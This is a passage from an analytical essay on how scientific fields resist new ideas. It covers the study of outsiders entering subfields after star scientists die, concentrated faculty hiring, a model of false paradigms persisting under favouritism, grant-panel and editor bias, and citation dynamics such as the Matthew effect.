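The newcomers' papers also did not show that the star had been wrong. Azoulay and colleagues scored these papers on a version of the disruption index and found no increase among the most disruptive 5 per cent. The growth was in the middle of the range, which they interpret as many small changes of direction that did not overturn earlier findings. The index has faults, so this evidence is weak, but it agrees with the other evidence that the newcomers brought different tools to the same questions.

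### What had kept the outsiders away?

The stars probably weren't blocking outsiders through official positions, since few of them held any that would have let them do so. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only three were journal editors. Leaving these scientists out of the analysis hardly changed the results.

The count of editors may be too low. Azoulay and colleagues had difficulty obtaining lists of editorial boards for so many journals over 30 years, so they relied largely on how many editorials a scientist had written. When they checked 50 stars who had written none, they found that one was an editor. At that rate, there would be about nine more editors among all the stars, still far too few to explain the effect.

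This rules out blocking through formal posts but not every kind of active resistance. A star with no post can still review papers anonymously, advise against a hire or make a dismissive remark at a conference. The study did not measure these, so the claim that the stars did nothing to keep people out is an inference from the few posts they held.

Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders chose to stay away. An outsider with a new approach has to decide whether to spend two or three years on a subject where a famous scientist and many loyal colleagues have already agreed on which questions to ask. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman makes the same point in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019). Scientists usually have more ideas than time, he says, so they may ask whether an idea is too controversial to be worth the effort of getting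 a hearing. If outsiders stay away because they expect a cold reception, nobody finds out whether they would have received one.

One commenter in *Do long lived scientists hold back their disciplines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that junior neuroscientists usually pick a research focus that avoids conflict with established stars, even if it is less promising. The commenter added that leading figures often become the gatekeepers of their topic, so others generally work on it in collaboration with them. Deterrence and control may therefore be hard to tell apart in practice. Azoulay told Inside Higher Ed that the barriers were probably both real and perceived.

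A formal barrier can have a much larger effect. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026) estimates that after the preprint server arXiv tightened its endorsement rules in January 2026, entry by newcomers fell by about 49 per cent in quantitative biology and in economics, but hardly at all in physics and mathematics.

### Evidence from splitting the sample

If a star's presence deters outsiders, more of them should enter the subfield after a more prominent star dies. If the star's colleagues can keep outsiders out afterwards, fewer should enter where those colleagues are close-knit or powerful. Azoulay and colleagues tested both ideas by splitting the subfields at the median on various measures and estimating the rise in non-collaborators' papers in each half. For the six measures of the subfield and its collaborators, they used only the more highly cited half of the stars,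 because there was little entry to explain after the deaths of the others.

The final column of the table shows the gap between the two coefficients divided by the standard error of that gap. This is a rough calculation from the published figures and assumes the halves are independent. Values below about 2 are compatible with chance.

| What the subfields were split by | Rise, lower half | Rise, upper half | Gap ÷ standard error |
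|---|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Star's number of papers | 6% | 12% | 0.9 |
| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% | 2.3 |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 7% | 13% | 1.1 |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | 22% | 7% | 2.2 |
| Share of references to the subfield's own papers | 17% | 10% | 1.0 |
| How often co-authors also publish with each other | 14% | 7% | 0.9 |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% | 0.8 |
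| Collaborators on NIH panels | 14% | −8% | 2.0 |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% | 1.2 |

Every gap is in the direction the theory predicts. More outsiders arrived after the deaths of more eminent stars, and fewer arrived in subfields that were intellectually uniform, socially close-knit or well supplied with influential collaborators. However, only three of the ten gaps reach 2. Azoulay and colleagues report that none of the differences in coherence (the three rows on similarity, references and co-authors) is statistically significant, so their test was evidently stricter than this rough one. The measures also overlap (stars with many papers, for example, tend to have many citations), so the agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it looks.

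The row on NIH panels is the most striking, since it suggests that no outsiders came in where the star's collaborators helped to award grants. It is also one of the least certain, because the upper half in that row contains only 1,552 of the 16,890 subfields and its margin of error runs from a fall of more than 20 per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent.

For the less cited stars, the pattern mostly disappears, and on two measures it reverses. Azoulay and colleagues found more entry in subfields that cited themselves heavily and in those where the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels. If these less cited stars deterred nobody, their collaborators had no barrier to maintain, which could explain a lack of differences between subfields but not the two reversals.

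Even a clear gap would only be a correlation. The main comparison can support a causal claim because deaths occur more or less at random across subfields, but powerful collaborators are not randomly distributed. A subfield whose members sit on grant panels may also be older, richer or more dependent on expensive methods, and any of these could put off outsiders by itself. Azoulay and colleagues say that the splits show conditional correlations, not causal effects.

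### Does mere presence explain the pattern?

Other results in the appendix make it less clear that eminent scientists scare outsiders away from their fields. If that were the whole explanation, the effect should be strongest for the most prestigious stars. But after the deaths of members of the national academies and Howard Hughes investigators, whom Azoulay and colleagues call "the elite within the elite", non-collaborators' papers rose by only 3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error is wide enough to include the average effect, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it doesn't support it either.

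The effect also came mainly from younger stars. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 11 per cent after the deaths of stars aged 60 or under, and by 1 per cent after the deaths of older ones. The difference could be chance. If it is real, it undercuts the popular reading of the study, that newcomers must wait for a field's old guard to die. Perhaps older stars already have less influence over their subject, or outsiders expect them to leave and have begun to move in. Either way, the study provides little evidence about retirement rules, because 85 per cent of these scientists died before they were 70.

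The star scientists who died do not seem to have been out of date. Azoulay and colleagues compared the age of the work each star cited with the age of the work others in the subfield cited. Entry into the subfield after the death was at least as large where the star had cited newer work than their colleagues as where the star had cited older work. It was largest in subfields where activity had been slowing. So the typical case may be a scientist who had kept up with the literature in a subfield that was running out of new ideas.

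A simpler explanation is ordinary competition rather than entrenchment. A productive laboratory answers many of the obvious questions in its area before anyone else can, so outsiders may stay away because they fear being beaten to results, not because they expect a hostile reception. The scientist's death would then free up questions, grants and journal space, and a better-funded star would leave more of each, which is what the table shows.

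Some evidence counts against the explanation that outsiders came to take up the star's unfinished questions. The star's close competitors were best placed to do that, yet their output did not increase. The additional papers drew on literature from outside the subfield, so they were probably not the papers the star would have written. Fear of a cold reception fits both facts better. But the study cannot directly separate the two motives, because nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away or why they came. A survey of scientists who entered a subfield shortly after such a death would be an inexpensive way to find out.

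### Was the change an improvement?

The newcomers' high citation counts don't prove that their work was better. Someone who brings a method from one subject to another has readers in both, and may be cited more for that reason alone. The citations show that other scientists used the new work, but not that patients or anyone else benefited from it.

Azoulay and colleagues found that non-collaborators did not publish more in total after a star's death. They conclude that the extra papers in the star's subfields replaced papers these scientists would have written elsewhere. The evidence for this is limited, because the check covered only scientists who had already published in the star's subfields before the death. It left out the complete outsiders, who account for most of the growth. Still, research time is limited, so the outsiders' new papers probably replaced other work too.

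Even if a subfield is better off without its star, science as a whole may not be. In the abstract of their earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". In the abstract of the published article, they left this out and wrote only that the loss of a star gives a field the chance to evolve in new directions. The more cautious version is better supported, because judging whether stars stay too long would require knowing the value of the work that the outsiders gave up.

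### Do other fields behave in the same way?

All 452 stars were life scientists whose careers could be traced in American records. Most researchers in the life sciences belong to small laboratories that cluster around narrow topics, so one person can dominate a topic and outsiders can see it. Azoulay and colleagues expect different results in other fields. In particle physics, where progress depends on access to a few very expensive machines, the rules for sharing those machines probably favour insiders as successors. In mathematics, where people work alone or in very small groups, newcomers may face fewer obstacles to begin with. Large clinical trials were the closest thing to big science in the study. Subfields that relied on them showed a rise of similar size, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure of.

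The subfields are also narrow, so the result is only limited evidence about whole paradigms. A discipline contains thousands of clusters like the one around spore formation in yeast, and a single death does not disturb its journals, textbooks or degree courses.

Independent tests appear to be scarce. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists well over a hundred entries for works that cite Azoulay and colleagues. In a January 2026 version of the list, no title indicated a repeat of the design in another discipline. The listed studies of star scientists' deaths, such as Rajat Khanna's from 2021, mainly examine the effects on co-authors. The index would miss many papers in sociology or physics journals, so a replication may exist elsewhere.

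Two later papers build on the result without testing it on a new set of deaths. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the same subfields and matched controls to study how scientific ideas spread, adjusting for the deaths. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) cites the finding as a case where a field's boundaries came down only after its structure had changed. It also argues that researchers who share methods, data and assumptions will keep confirming each other's results, whether or not those results hold more widely. This would help explain why a subfield can look healthy to its members while outsiders still have something to add.

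Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin's replication data (2019) are public, so other researchers can check the original calculations. A new sample would be more useful, and it could come from outside biology. Mathematics looks like a good candidate, because Azoulay and colleagues expect newcomers to meet less resistance there. If outsiders surged into a specialty after a leading mathematician's death, just as they did in biomedicine, the explanation would have to be something other than how biologists organise their laboratories.

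## How do hiring, training and gatekeeping keep an approach in place?

Hardly any of the star scientists whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied sat on grant panels or edited journals. Gatekeeping could still help an approach last, because most of it consists of routine decisions by people who aren't famous. A professor takes on a doctoral student and teaches her a way of working. A department hires her, and senior colleagues later decide whether to give her tenure, a post she can keep until she retires. Along the way, panels judge her grant applications and editors judge her papers.

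In 2015, only 15 per cent of American doctoral graduates obtained a faculty position within three years of their doctorate, according to *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering*. When so many candidates compete for each post, a slight preference for one school of thought may decide who gets it.

### A few universities train most professors

In 2015, Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore mapped which departments hire whose graduates in computer science, business and history. *The Mathematics of Mathematics* (2023) gives their sample as 19,000 faculty members in 461 departments. In computer science, 18 of the 205 departments that award doctorates in the United States and Canada had trained half of all faculty.

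*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this to every field, using records of 295,089 professors at 368 American universities from 2011 to 2020. Among those with American doctorates, 80 per cent had trained at about a fifth of the universities. Eight universities trained a fifth of these professors, and the 308 that produced the fewest together trained another fifth. The top five (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford) trained more American professors than all foreign universities combined.

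Wapman and colleagues also ranked universities by prestige, counting a university as prestigious if other prestigious universities hire its graduates. Depending on the field, only 5 to 23 per cent of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. Some of this imbalance would arise in any system where a few universities produce most of the graduates. To allow for that, they shuffled the hires at random while keeping fixed how many graduates each university placed and how many professors it hired. The real hierarchy was steeper than the shuffled ones in 94 of 107 fields.

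The concentration increases after hiring. Professors who trained at universities that produce few faculty were nearly twice as likely to leave academia in a given year. Because most professors move down the hierarchy, a typical professor can expect to train only about 40 per cent as many future professors as their adviser did. If students take their approach from their advisers, advisers at a few top departments have far more influence over the next generation than advisers elsewhere.

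About 9 per cent of American professors work at the university that awarded their doctorate, where they are probably least likely to bring in anything unfamiliar. The rate is 36 per cent in Russia and 73 per cent in Portugal. However, American professors hired this way leave at 1.2 times the rate of others, so universities there don't seem especially good at keeping their own graduates.

These figures don't show that the leading departments teach the same thing. Eight universities could hold different views, and a single university such as Harvard can house opposing schools of thought. The concentration may also be partly earned, if the leading departments attract better students or train them better. Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, found that a candidate's publication record and the prestige of the universities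 involved both affected hiring.

But a hierarchy can also sustain itself. In a model from *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021), a university's chance of supplying each new hire is proportional to the number of its graduates already hired anywhere. This rule best reproduced the inequality in real hiring networks, and under rules of this kind universities' positions hardly changed over time. Past success in placing graduates could therefore be enough to preserve a ranking, but the model doesn't show that it preserves the real one.

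### How ideas travel with new hires

Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, examined whether new professors bring their research topics with them. They traced how five topics reached computer science departments by finding the first professor in each department to publish on the topic. They attributed the adoption to hiring if that professor had recently arrived and had already worked on the topic elsewhere, but not if an existing professor had taken it up.

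Morgan and colleagues found 241 adoptions and attributed 88 of them, or 37 per cent, to hiring. Departments hire all the time, so some of the 88 would be coincidences. To estimate how many, they kept every professor's publication dates but randomly reassigned the paper titles.

| Topic | Adoptions through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Topic modelling (finding themes in collections of text) | 35% | 23% |
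| Incremental computation (updating a result without starting again) | 39% | 20% |
| Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) | 35% | 34% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Mechanism design (writing rules for self-interested participants) | 48% | 21% |

Hiring made a statistically significant difference for every topic except deep learning, which may have become so popular that professors took it up without a new colleague's influence. For the other four topics, the excess over chance was 10 to 27 percentage points. Hiring does spread ideas, then, but most adoptions (63 per cent) happened when someone already in the department started working on the topic. This is some evidence against the view that fields change only by replacing people, although taking up a new topic is much easier than giving up a paradigm.

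When a topic did arrive with a new hire, it moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one 81 per cent of the time. This does not by itself show that ideas from elite departments have a special advantage, because most hires move in that direction anyway. According to Morgan and colleagues, only 9 to 14 per cent of professors in the earlier hiring studies moved to a more prestigious university.

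Morgan and colleagues then simulated how far an idea could travel through the hiring network. A department that adopts an idea gets one chance to pass it along each of its hiring links, with probability *p*, which stands for the idea's quality. Good ideas spread widely wherever they began. Mediocre ones went much further if they began at a prestigious university. To compare starting points, they fitted a formula in which an idea's reach depends on

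p* = −p / log(1 − d)

where *d* is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. By this formula, an idea from the fifth tenth needs a *p* about 6.6 times as high to reach as many departments as one from the top tenth. The advantage largely follows from the assumption that ideas travel along hiring links, because prestigious departments have more of them. It survived when the simulation also let ideas jump between unconnected departments, as they might through conferences or reading.

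Hiring can spread a new approach as well as preserve an old one. Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to calculate how particles interact, spread to other universities through a small group of postdoctoral researchers from a single institution. If the leading departments adopt a new approach, it will spread through the same hiring network that spread the old one.

### How a worse paradigm can win

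Hiring can keep a worse approach in place only if something stops its weaker results from counting against it. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018), the economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat show mathematically that mild favouritism can do this when a field's tests are weak.

One model has two paradigms, one of which describes the world better, though nobody knows which. Tenured scientists in both camps train students at the same rate, and students adopt their adviser's paradigm and never change it. A single tenured scientist, chosen at random, then decides whether each student gets tenure. Those who do go on to train students and evaluate candidates themselves.

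The better paradigm leads to better research on average, but luck and skill matter too, so evaluators make mistakes. Without favouritism, they would turn down candidates from the better paradigm with probability α and approve candidates from the worse one with probability β. The chance that an unbiased evaluator turns down a candidate from the worse paradigm is therefore 1 − β, which Akerlof and Michaillat call the "power" of the field, by analogy with a statistical test.

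They then add homophily, a preference for people like oneself. An evaluator's chance of rejecting a better-paradigm candidate falls by a fraction ε if the evaluator shares that paradigm and rises by the same fraction if not. The chance of approving a worse-paradigm candidate shifts in the same way. If σ is the share of tenured scientists in the better paradigm, the pass rate of its candidates minus that of their rivals is

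J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

and the share changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ)

where λ is the rate at which each tenured scientist trains students. The better paradigm gains whenever J is positive.

Without favouritism, J is always positive, so the better paradigm wins eventually even if the tests are poor. With favouritism, it wins from any starting point only if the tests are good enough, which here means that 1 − β is at least α + ε/(1 + ε). Otherwise it has to start above a threshold share:

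σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

Suppose unbiased evaluators would pass 60 per cent of candidates from the better paradigm and 50 per cent from the worse one, and that ε is 0.2. The threshold is then about 22 per cent of tenured posts. The better paradigm takes over if it starts with 30 per cent of the posts but disappears if it starts with 15 per cent, even though its scientists do better work and their opponents are no more biased than they are. If better tests cut the worse paradigm's unbiased pass rate to 20 per cent, the better one takes over however few supporters it starts with.

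Akerlof and Michaillat report that a field can still get stuck with the worse paradigm if a committee decides instead of one person, or if the better paradigm's scientists train more students. Their model's most doubtful assumption is that nobody changes sides. Planck did, and so did many of the older geologists who accepted plate tectonics. Every such convert helps the better paradigm, so the model probably exaggerates how easily a field gets stuck.

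### An example with invented numbers

A simpler case shows why the majority has the advantage even when both sides are equally biased. None of its figures comes from a study. Suppose 80 per cent of the evaluators in a field hold view A and 20 per cent hold view B. Each approves candidates of their own school with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.3. If one randomly chosen evaluator judges each candidate, the pass rates are

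A: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.54

B: (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.36

B therefore gains ground only if its better results add more than 0.18 to its pass rate. If they add nothing, and every evaluator trains one candidate, B supplies 20 per cent of the candidates but only 14 per cent of those who pass. When those people become the evaluators, B's share of the next group to pass falls to about 9 per cent. B's handicap grows as its share of evaluators shrinks. If 90 per cent of evaluators were on A's side, B would need an advantage of more than 0.24.

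A strong test helps B because B's better results count for more and evaluators have less room to follow their preferences. If a clear experiment changed the two approval rates from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.4, B would need an advantage of only 0.06.

Outside evaluators help B gain ground only if they can recognise at least part of what makes its work better. Replacing half of the panel with people who favour neither school halves B's handicap, to 0.09. But if these outsiders know too little to recognise B's better results, they also halve the benefit B gets from those results. B then still gains ground only if that benefit would have been more than 0.18 with a panel of experts alone.

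### Four cases from history

Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate their model with four cases. In two of them, the field had no strong test. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the planets orbit the Sun, but he won few converts for almost a century, until Kepler's work on orbits and Galileo's telescope observations made the older system hard to defend. Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer, argued in 1887 that an economy could have the capacity to produce more than its customers would buy. Economists dismissed the idea until the Great Depression and Keynes.

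In the other two cases, physicians had good evidence but did not use it to decide who joined the profession. In the 1830s, Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of their illness with patients bled later, and found that those bled early died at a 76 per cent higher rate. John Hughes Bennett later treated 105 pneumonia patients without bleeding them and lost none, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. In 1909, a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for robust patients, and it gave similar advice as late as 1942.

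Radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, is the clearest example of training helping to keep an approach in place. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics showing that patients survived no longer after it than after much smaller operations. It still made up 86 per cent of breast cancer surgery in 1968, and a randomised trial confirmed Crile's result only in 1981. Trainees qualified as breast surgeons by showing they could perform the radical operation well. The examination tested their skill at the operation, not whether patients needed it, so it could help keep the operation in use without any examiner being biased against Crile.

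These cases show that inferior ideas can last for decades, but they are weaker evidence that favouritism is the reason. Astronomers who rejected Copernicus before the telescope may have lacked a good reason to believe him. Crocker was never a candidate for a professorship, so the economists who dismissed him were not deciding on his promotion. Akerlof and Michaillat also chose cases that fit their argument. A proper test would include fields with weak evidence where the better theory won anyway.

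### Grant panels know more about work close to their own

The economist Danielle Li studied NIH grant panels in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) and concluded that their members were both more biased about projects in their own area and better informed about them. Keeping evaluators away from work like their own would reduce the bias, but she found that it could also make funding decisions worse.

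Favour is difficult to separate from merit. Li's 2013 draft describes how she did it with almost 100,000 applications. She counted a panel member as related to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so comparing applicants with and without related reviewers would confuse favour with merit. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members, but by a different mix of permanent and temporary members. Permanent and temporary members had similar qualifications, but permanent members, who serve for four years, had more influence.

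Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. NIH applicants have to show such extensive preliminary results that they often publish the work even without the grant. Li therefore matched each application to papers the applicant published soon after the meeting and used their citations to measure its quality. Pure favouritism would help strong and weak applications alike, while pure expertise would help only the strong ones and hurt the weak ones, because a reviewer who knows the area can tell them apart. Li found evidence of both favouritism and expertise in the decisions.

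Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent in relative terms, so a 20 per cent chance would become about 20.6 per cent. An improvement in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation had about the same effect. Ignoring these relationships would have removed the members' knowledge along with their favouritism, and by the 2013 draft's estimate it would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 per cent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in the published version at around 3 per cent. The benefit of allowing the relationships is therefore small, and the published abstract describes expertise as only "weakly" outweighing bias.

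This is good evidence that closeness is not just prejudice. It doesn't settle whether panels protect a dominant paradigm, because Li measured quality by citations. When most of a field's researchers follow one approach, so do most of the people who might cite it. A panel that consistently backed the majority could therefore look well informed by this measure even if the majority was wrong. Li also told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like a club may put students off before they apply, and no study of applications can detect that.

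Reviewers don't always favour proposals close to their own work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, by Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. This may be consistent with Li's result if reviewers favour people whose work they know and use, rather than every proposal in their area. They could not have favoured those people if the blinding hid applicants' names. Experts may also see flaws that others miss.

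The favour Li measured is much smaller than the one in the invented example, where an evaluator of the same school doubled a candidate's chances. As a rough comparison, if ε is 0.031 in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, the better paradigm wins from any starting point as long as unbiased evaluators would pass its candidates at a rate just three percentage points higher than the worse paradigm's. At that level of bias, a worse paradigm would survive only where evaluators could barely tell good work from bad. The required gap would be larger if a panel had several related members, or if evaluators had similar preferences at every stage of a career. Favour between true allies could also be stronger than Li's figure, because citing someone's work is a poor proxy for sharing their paradigm.

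### Editors publish more of their own papers

Journal editors seem to help their colleagues get published. Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014), in *Networks and productivity*, studied more than 50,000 articles in 30 leading economics and finance journals. They found that an editor's university published about twice as many papers in the journal during the editor's term as at other times. The increase began and ended with the term.

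Brogaard and colleagues did not think this was nepotism, because papers from the editor's university were cited more than others in the same journal, by 10 to 20 per cent in their 2012 draft. They concluded that editors know their colleagues' work well enough to spot good papers that a stranger would consider too risky. If so, editors resemble Li's grant reviewers.

In *Network effects or rent extraction?*, Ductor and Visser (2022) studied 106 economics journals from 1990 to 2011 and found that a department published 27 per cent more papers in a journal while one of its members was on the editorial board. But the board members themselves, rather than their colleagues, had written or co-written 73 per cent of the extra papers. In a set of 28 journals almost identical to the one Brogaard and colleagues used, board members had written or co-written essentially all of the extra papers.

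The gain was small in absolute terms. A department published about 0.16 more papers a year in the journal, or one more every six years. Papers without the board member as an author accounted for about 0.04 of that, or one every 23 years, and they increased only after the member had served for six years.

Ductor and Visser also found no sign that board members were finding good papers that others had overlooked. Papers that board members wrote alone received about 24 per cent fewer citations if the journal published them during the author's term on the board. Citations to their colleagues' papers did not change. This looks more like board members using the position to benefit themselves than a school of thought favouring its members.

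Editors and reviewers do seem to favour acquaintances in weaker ways. *Clubs and Networks in Economics*, by Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, concludes that networks play a large role in editors' and reviewers' decisions at the *Journal of Human Resources*. According to Ductor and Visser, it found that authors who had ever been colleagues of an editor were 4.6 percentage points less likely to have a paper rejected without review, against an average rejection rate of 37 per cent at that stage. But colleagues do not necessarily share an approach, and a department may hire people precisely because they disagree.

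### Do worse ideas survive because of this?

It is well established that hiring is concentrated and that evaluators show some favour towards familiar people or work close to their own. The claim that worse ideas survive as a result is an inference, because none of these hiring, grant or journal studies recorded which paradigm a candidate, applicant or author belonged to. Wapman and colleagues had data on where professors had trained, Li on whom reviewers had cited, and Brogaard and colleagues on where authors worked. The inference depends on the assumptions that students stay loyal to what they learned and that evaluators favour the approach and not just the person. Akerlof and Michaillat assume the first and cite studies of favouritism between schools of thought for the second.

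Inferior methods could also spread through hiring without any favouritism. *The natural selection of bad science* discusses why researchers keep running studies with too few subjects to detect the effects they are looking for. One explanation is that researchers in some traditions hold mistaken beliefs about statistics that make positive results more likely, whether or not the results are true. They then publish more, get more of the jobs and train more students than researchers in more careful traditions. Everyone involved may sincerely believe they are doing good science. This explanation too is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits Way and colleagues' finding that a candidate's output affects hiring.

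The two explanations call for different remedies. If evaluators favour their own school, adding informed outsiders to the panel should help. If they reward whoever publishes most, outsiders who also count papers would make the same mistake, so the panel would have to check whether a candidate's results hold up.

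## How do citations and the cost of changing topic hold researchers in place?

Committees that judge researchers by their output usually look at citations too. Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, and researchers who move to an unfamiliar subject tend to be cited less. Both patterns give researchers reasons to stay close to established work, even if no editor or panel rejects them.

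### The Matthew effect

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. The term now covers cumulative advantage in general, including that of papers that are already well cited.

Reference lists can help a widely cited paper gain more citations. A researcher finds much of the earlier work on her subject in other papers' references, so she is more likely to come across a paper that many of them cite. If she cites it too, other researchers can find it through her paper.

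Suppose two papers are equally good, but by luck paper A has three citations and paper B has one. Each later author cites one of the two, choosing each with probability proportional to its citations so far. The next author therefore picks A with probability 3/4. If she does, the author after her picks A with probability 4/5. By the time the papers have 100 citations between them, the expected split is 75 to 25, so A's expected lead has grown from two to 50. In the long run, B ends up ahead in only one case in eight.

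The lead matters much less if some authors read both papers before choosing which to cite. If half the authors do this and are equally likely to cite either, the expected split at 100 citations is about 55 to 45, and it keeps moving towards equality.

Better papers also attract more citations, so measuring the Matthew effect requires comparing work of equal quality. Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force*, describe two such comparisons. In the MusicLab experiment, separate groups of listeners chose among the same songs while seeing their own group's download counts, and a song could do well in one group and badly in another. Another study compared papers that scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them with similar papers by scientists it had not appointed. Azoulay and his co-authors conclude that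 the Matthew effect in science is real but seems relatively small.

### Large fields keep the same favourites

The ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and correlated each ranking with the next year's. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000.

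Citations also became more concentrated as fields grew. The table shows the figures for electrical and electronic engineering.

| Papers published per year | Share of citations to top 0.1% | Share to top 1% | Share to bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

In the largest fields, the top 1 per cent of papers received as many citations each year as they had the year before. Papers just below them received about 17 per cent fewer each year. At that rate, a paper's annual citations would fall to less than a sixth of their original number in ten years.

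Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to well-known ones, which pushes authors to cite those papers and avoid ideas that don't fit them. They also suggest that new ideas compete for attention, so none gathers a following gradually. Among papers published in 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1 per cent of their field, the predicted median time to get there was nine years in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field publishing 100,000.

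Part of the stability in rankings is probably statistical. Chance will often reverse the order of two papers that average 10 and 12 citations a year, but almost never the order of two that average 1,000 and 1,200. Rankings should therefore be steadier in large fields even without any entrenchment. Chance can't explain the growing concentration of citations, however, because it makes citations look more unequal when the numbers are small.

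Fields also mature as they grow. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that a small field might settle on a fruitful set of papers, which then helps the field grow. They found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

One of their results bears on Planck's principle. Veteran scientists cited the most-cited papers more often as their field grew, and the field's size when they published an article mattered much more than its size when they entered it. The habit therefore seems to come mainly from current conditions rather than from what scientists learned when they were young. If so, a new generation working in the same crowded field would probably cite the same way.

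### How a claim gained authority through selective citation

A stable set of favourite papers does no harm if those papers are right, but the neurologist Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a case in which the favourites had weak support. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected all 242 PubMed papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

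Of the ten most important papers that presented experimental data, four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each.

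Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, and its researchers left out their own inconvenient results, so hostility to outsiders does not explain the gap.

Review articles then spread the claim without adding data. Greenberg traced chains of citations from paper to paper and found that 95 per cent passed through four reviews by a single research group. An author who relied on those reviews would have had little chance of learning that contrary results existed. Some statements also became more certain as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent" early changes in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that they come before other damage.

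Greenberg found the same habits in grant applications. He obtained nine proposals that the NIH had funded, and eight of them cited selectively or made claims their sources did not support. He argues that joining a popular belief can be sensible for an individual, since a grant application needs a hypothesis grounded in the published literature, but that doing so can make it harder for anyone to discover that the belief is unsound.

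Greenberg's results show how a belief can gain authority even when no one blocks the contrary evidence from being published in journals. But he studied only one claim, which he chose himself, so his results do not show how common such cases are. He also did not test whether the claim was true.

### Citations after a scientist's death

How a paper is received also depends on who promotes it. When a scientist dies, their papers stay the same, but the scientist can no longer promote the work and colleagues may promote it more. Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan therefore compared 27,147 papers by 720 elite life scientists who had died with similar papers by scientists who were still alive.

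After the scientists died, their papers received 7.4 per cent more citations than the comparison papers. The increase was 91 per cent for the least-cited tenth of each scientist's papers, though these had very few citations to begin with. The middle half of each scientist's papers showed no increase.

Tributes may explain part of this. Between one year before their deaths and four years after, 49 per cent of the dead scientists were honoured in at least one article, such as an obituary or a retrospective, compared with 6 per cent of the living scientists over an equivalent period. Former co-authors, trainees and other close colleagues wrote most of the tributes to the dead, but the extra citations came from a much wider group.

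According to the abstract of the published version, *Death of the salesman but not the sales force* (2019), the pattern seems "largely explained" by the efforts of associates. That is too strong. In the working paper's test, tributes accounted for about 41 per cent of the effect, and Azoulay and his co-authors call even this evidence only suggestive, because scientists who receive tributes may differ in other ways from those who don't.

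A star scientist's death can open a subfield to outsiders, as Azoulay and colleagues found in their study of 452 star scientists. It can also draw more attention to the scientist's old papers, so the work can stay influential after the scientist no longer deters outsiders.

### The pivot penalty

A researcher who wants to leave a crowded subject usually pays for it in citations. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied this cost across millions of papers and patents. For papers, they measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals she cited in a new paper with those she had cited before:

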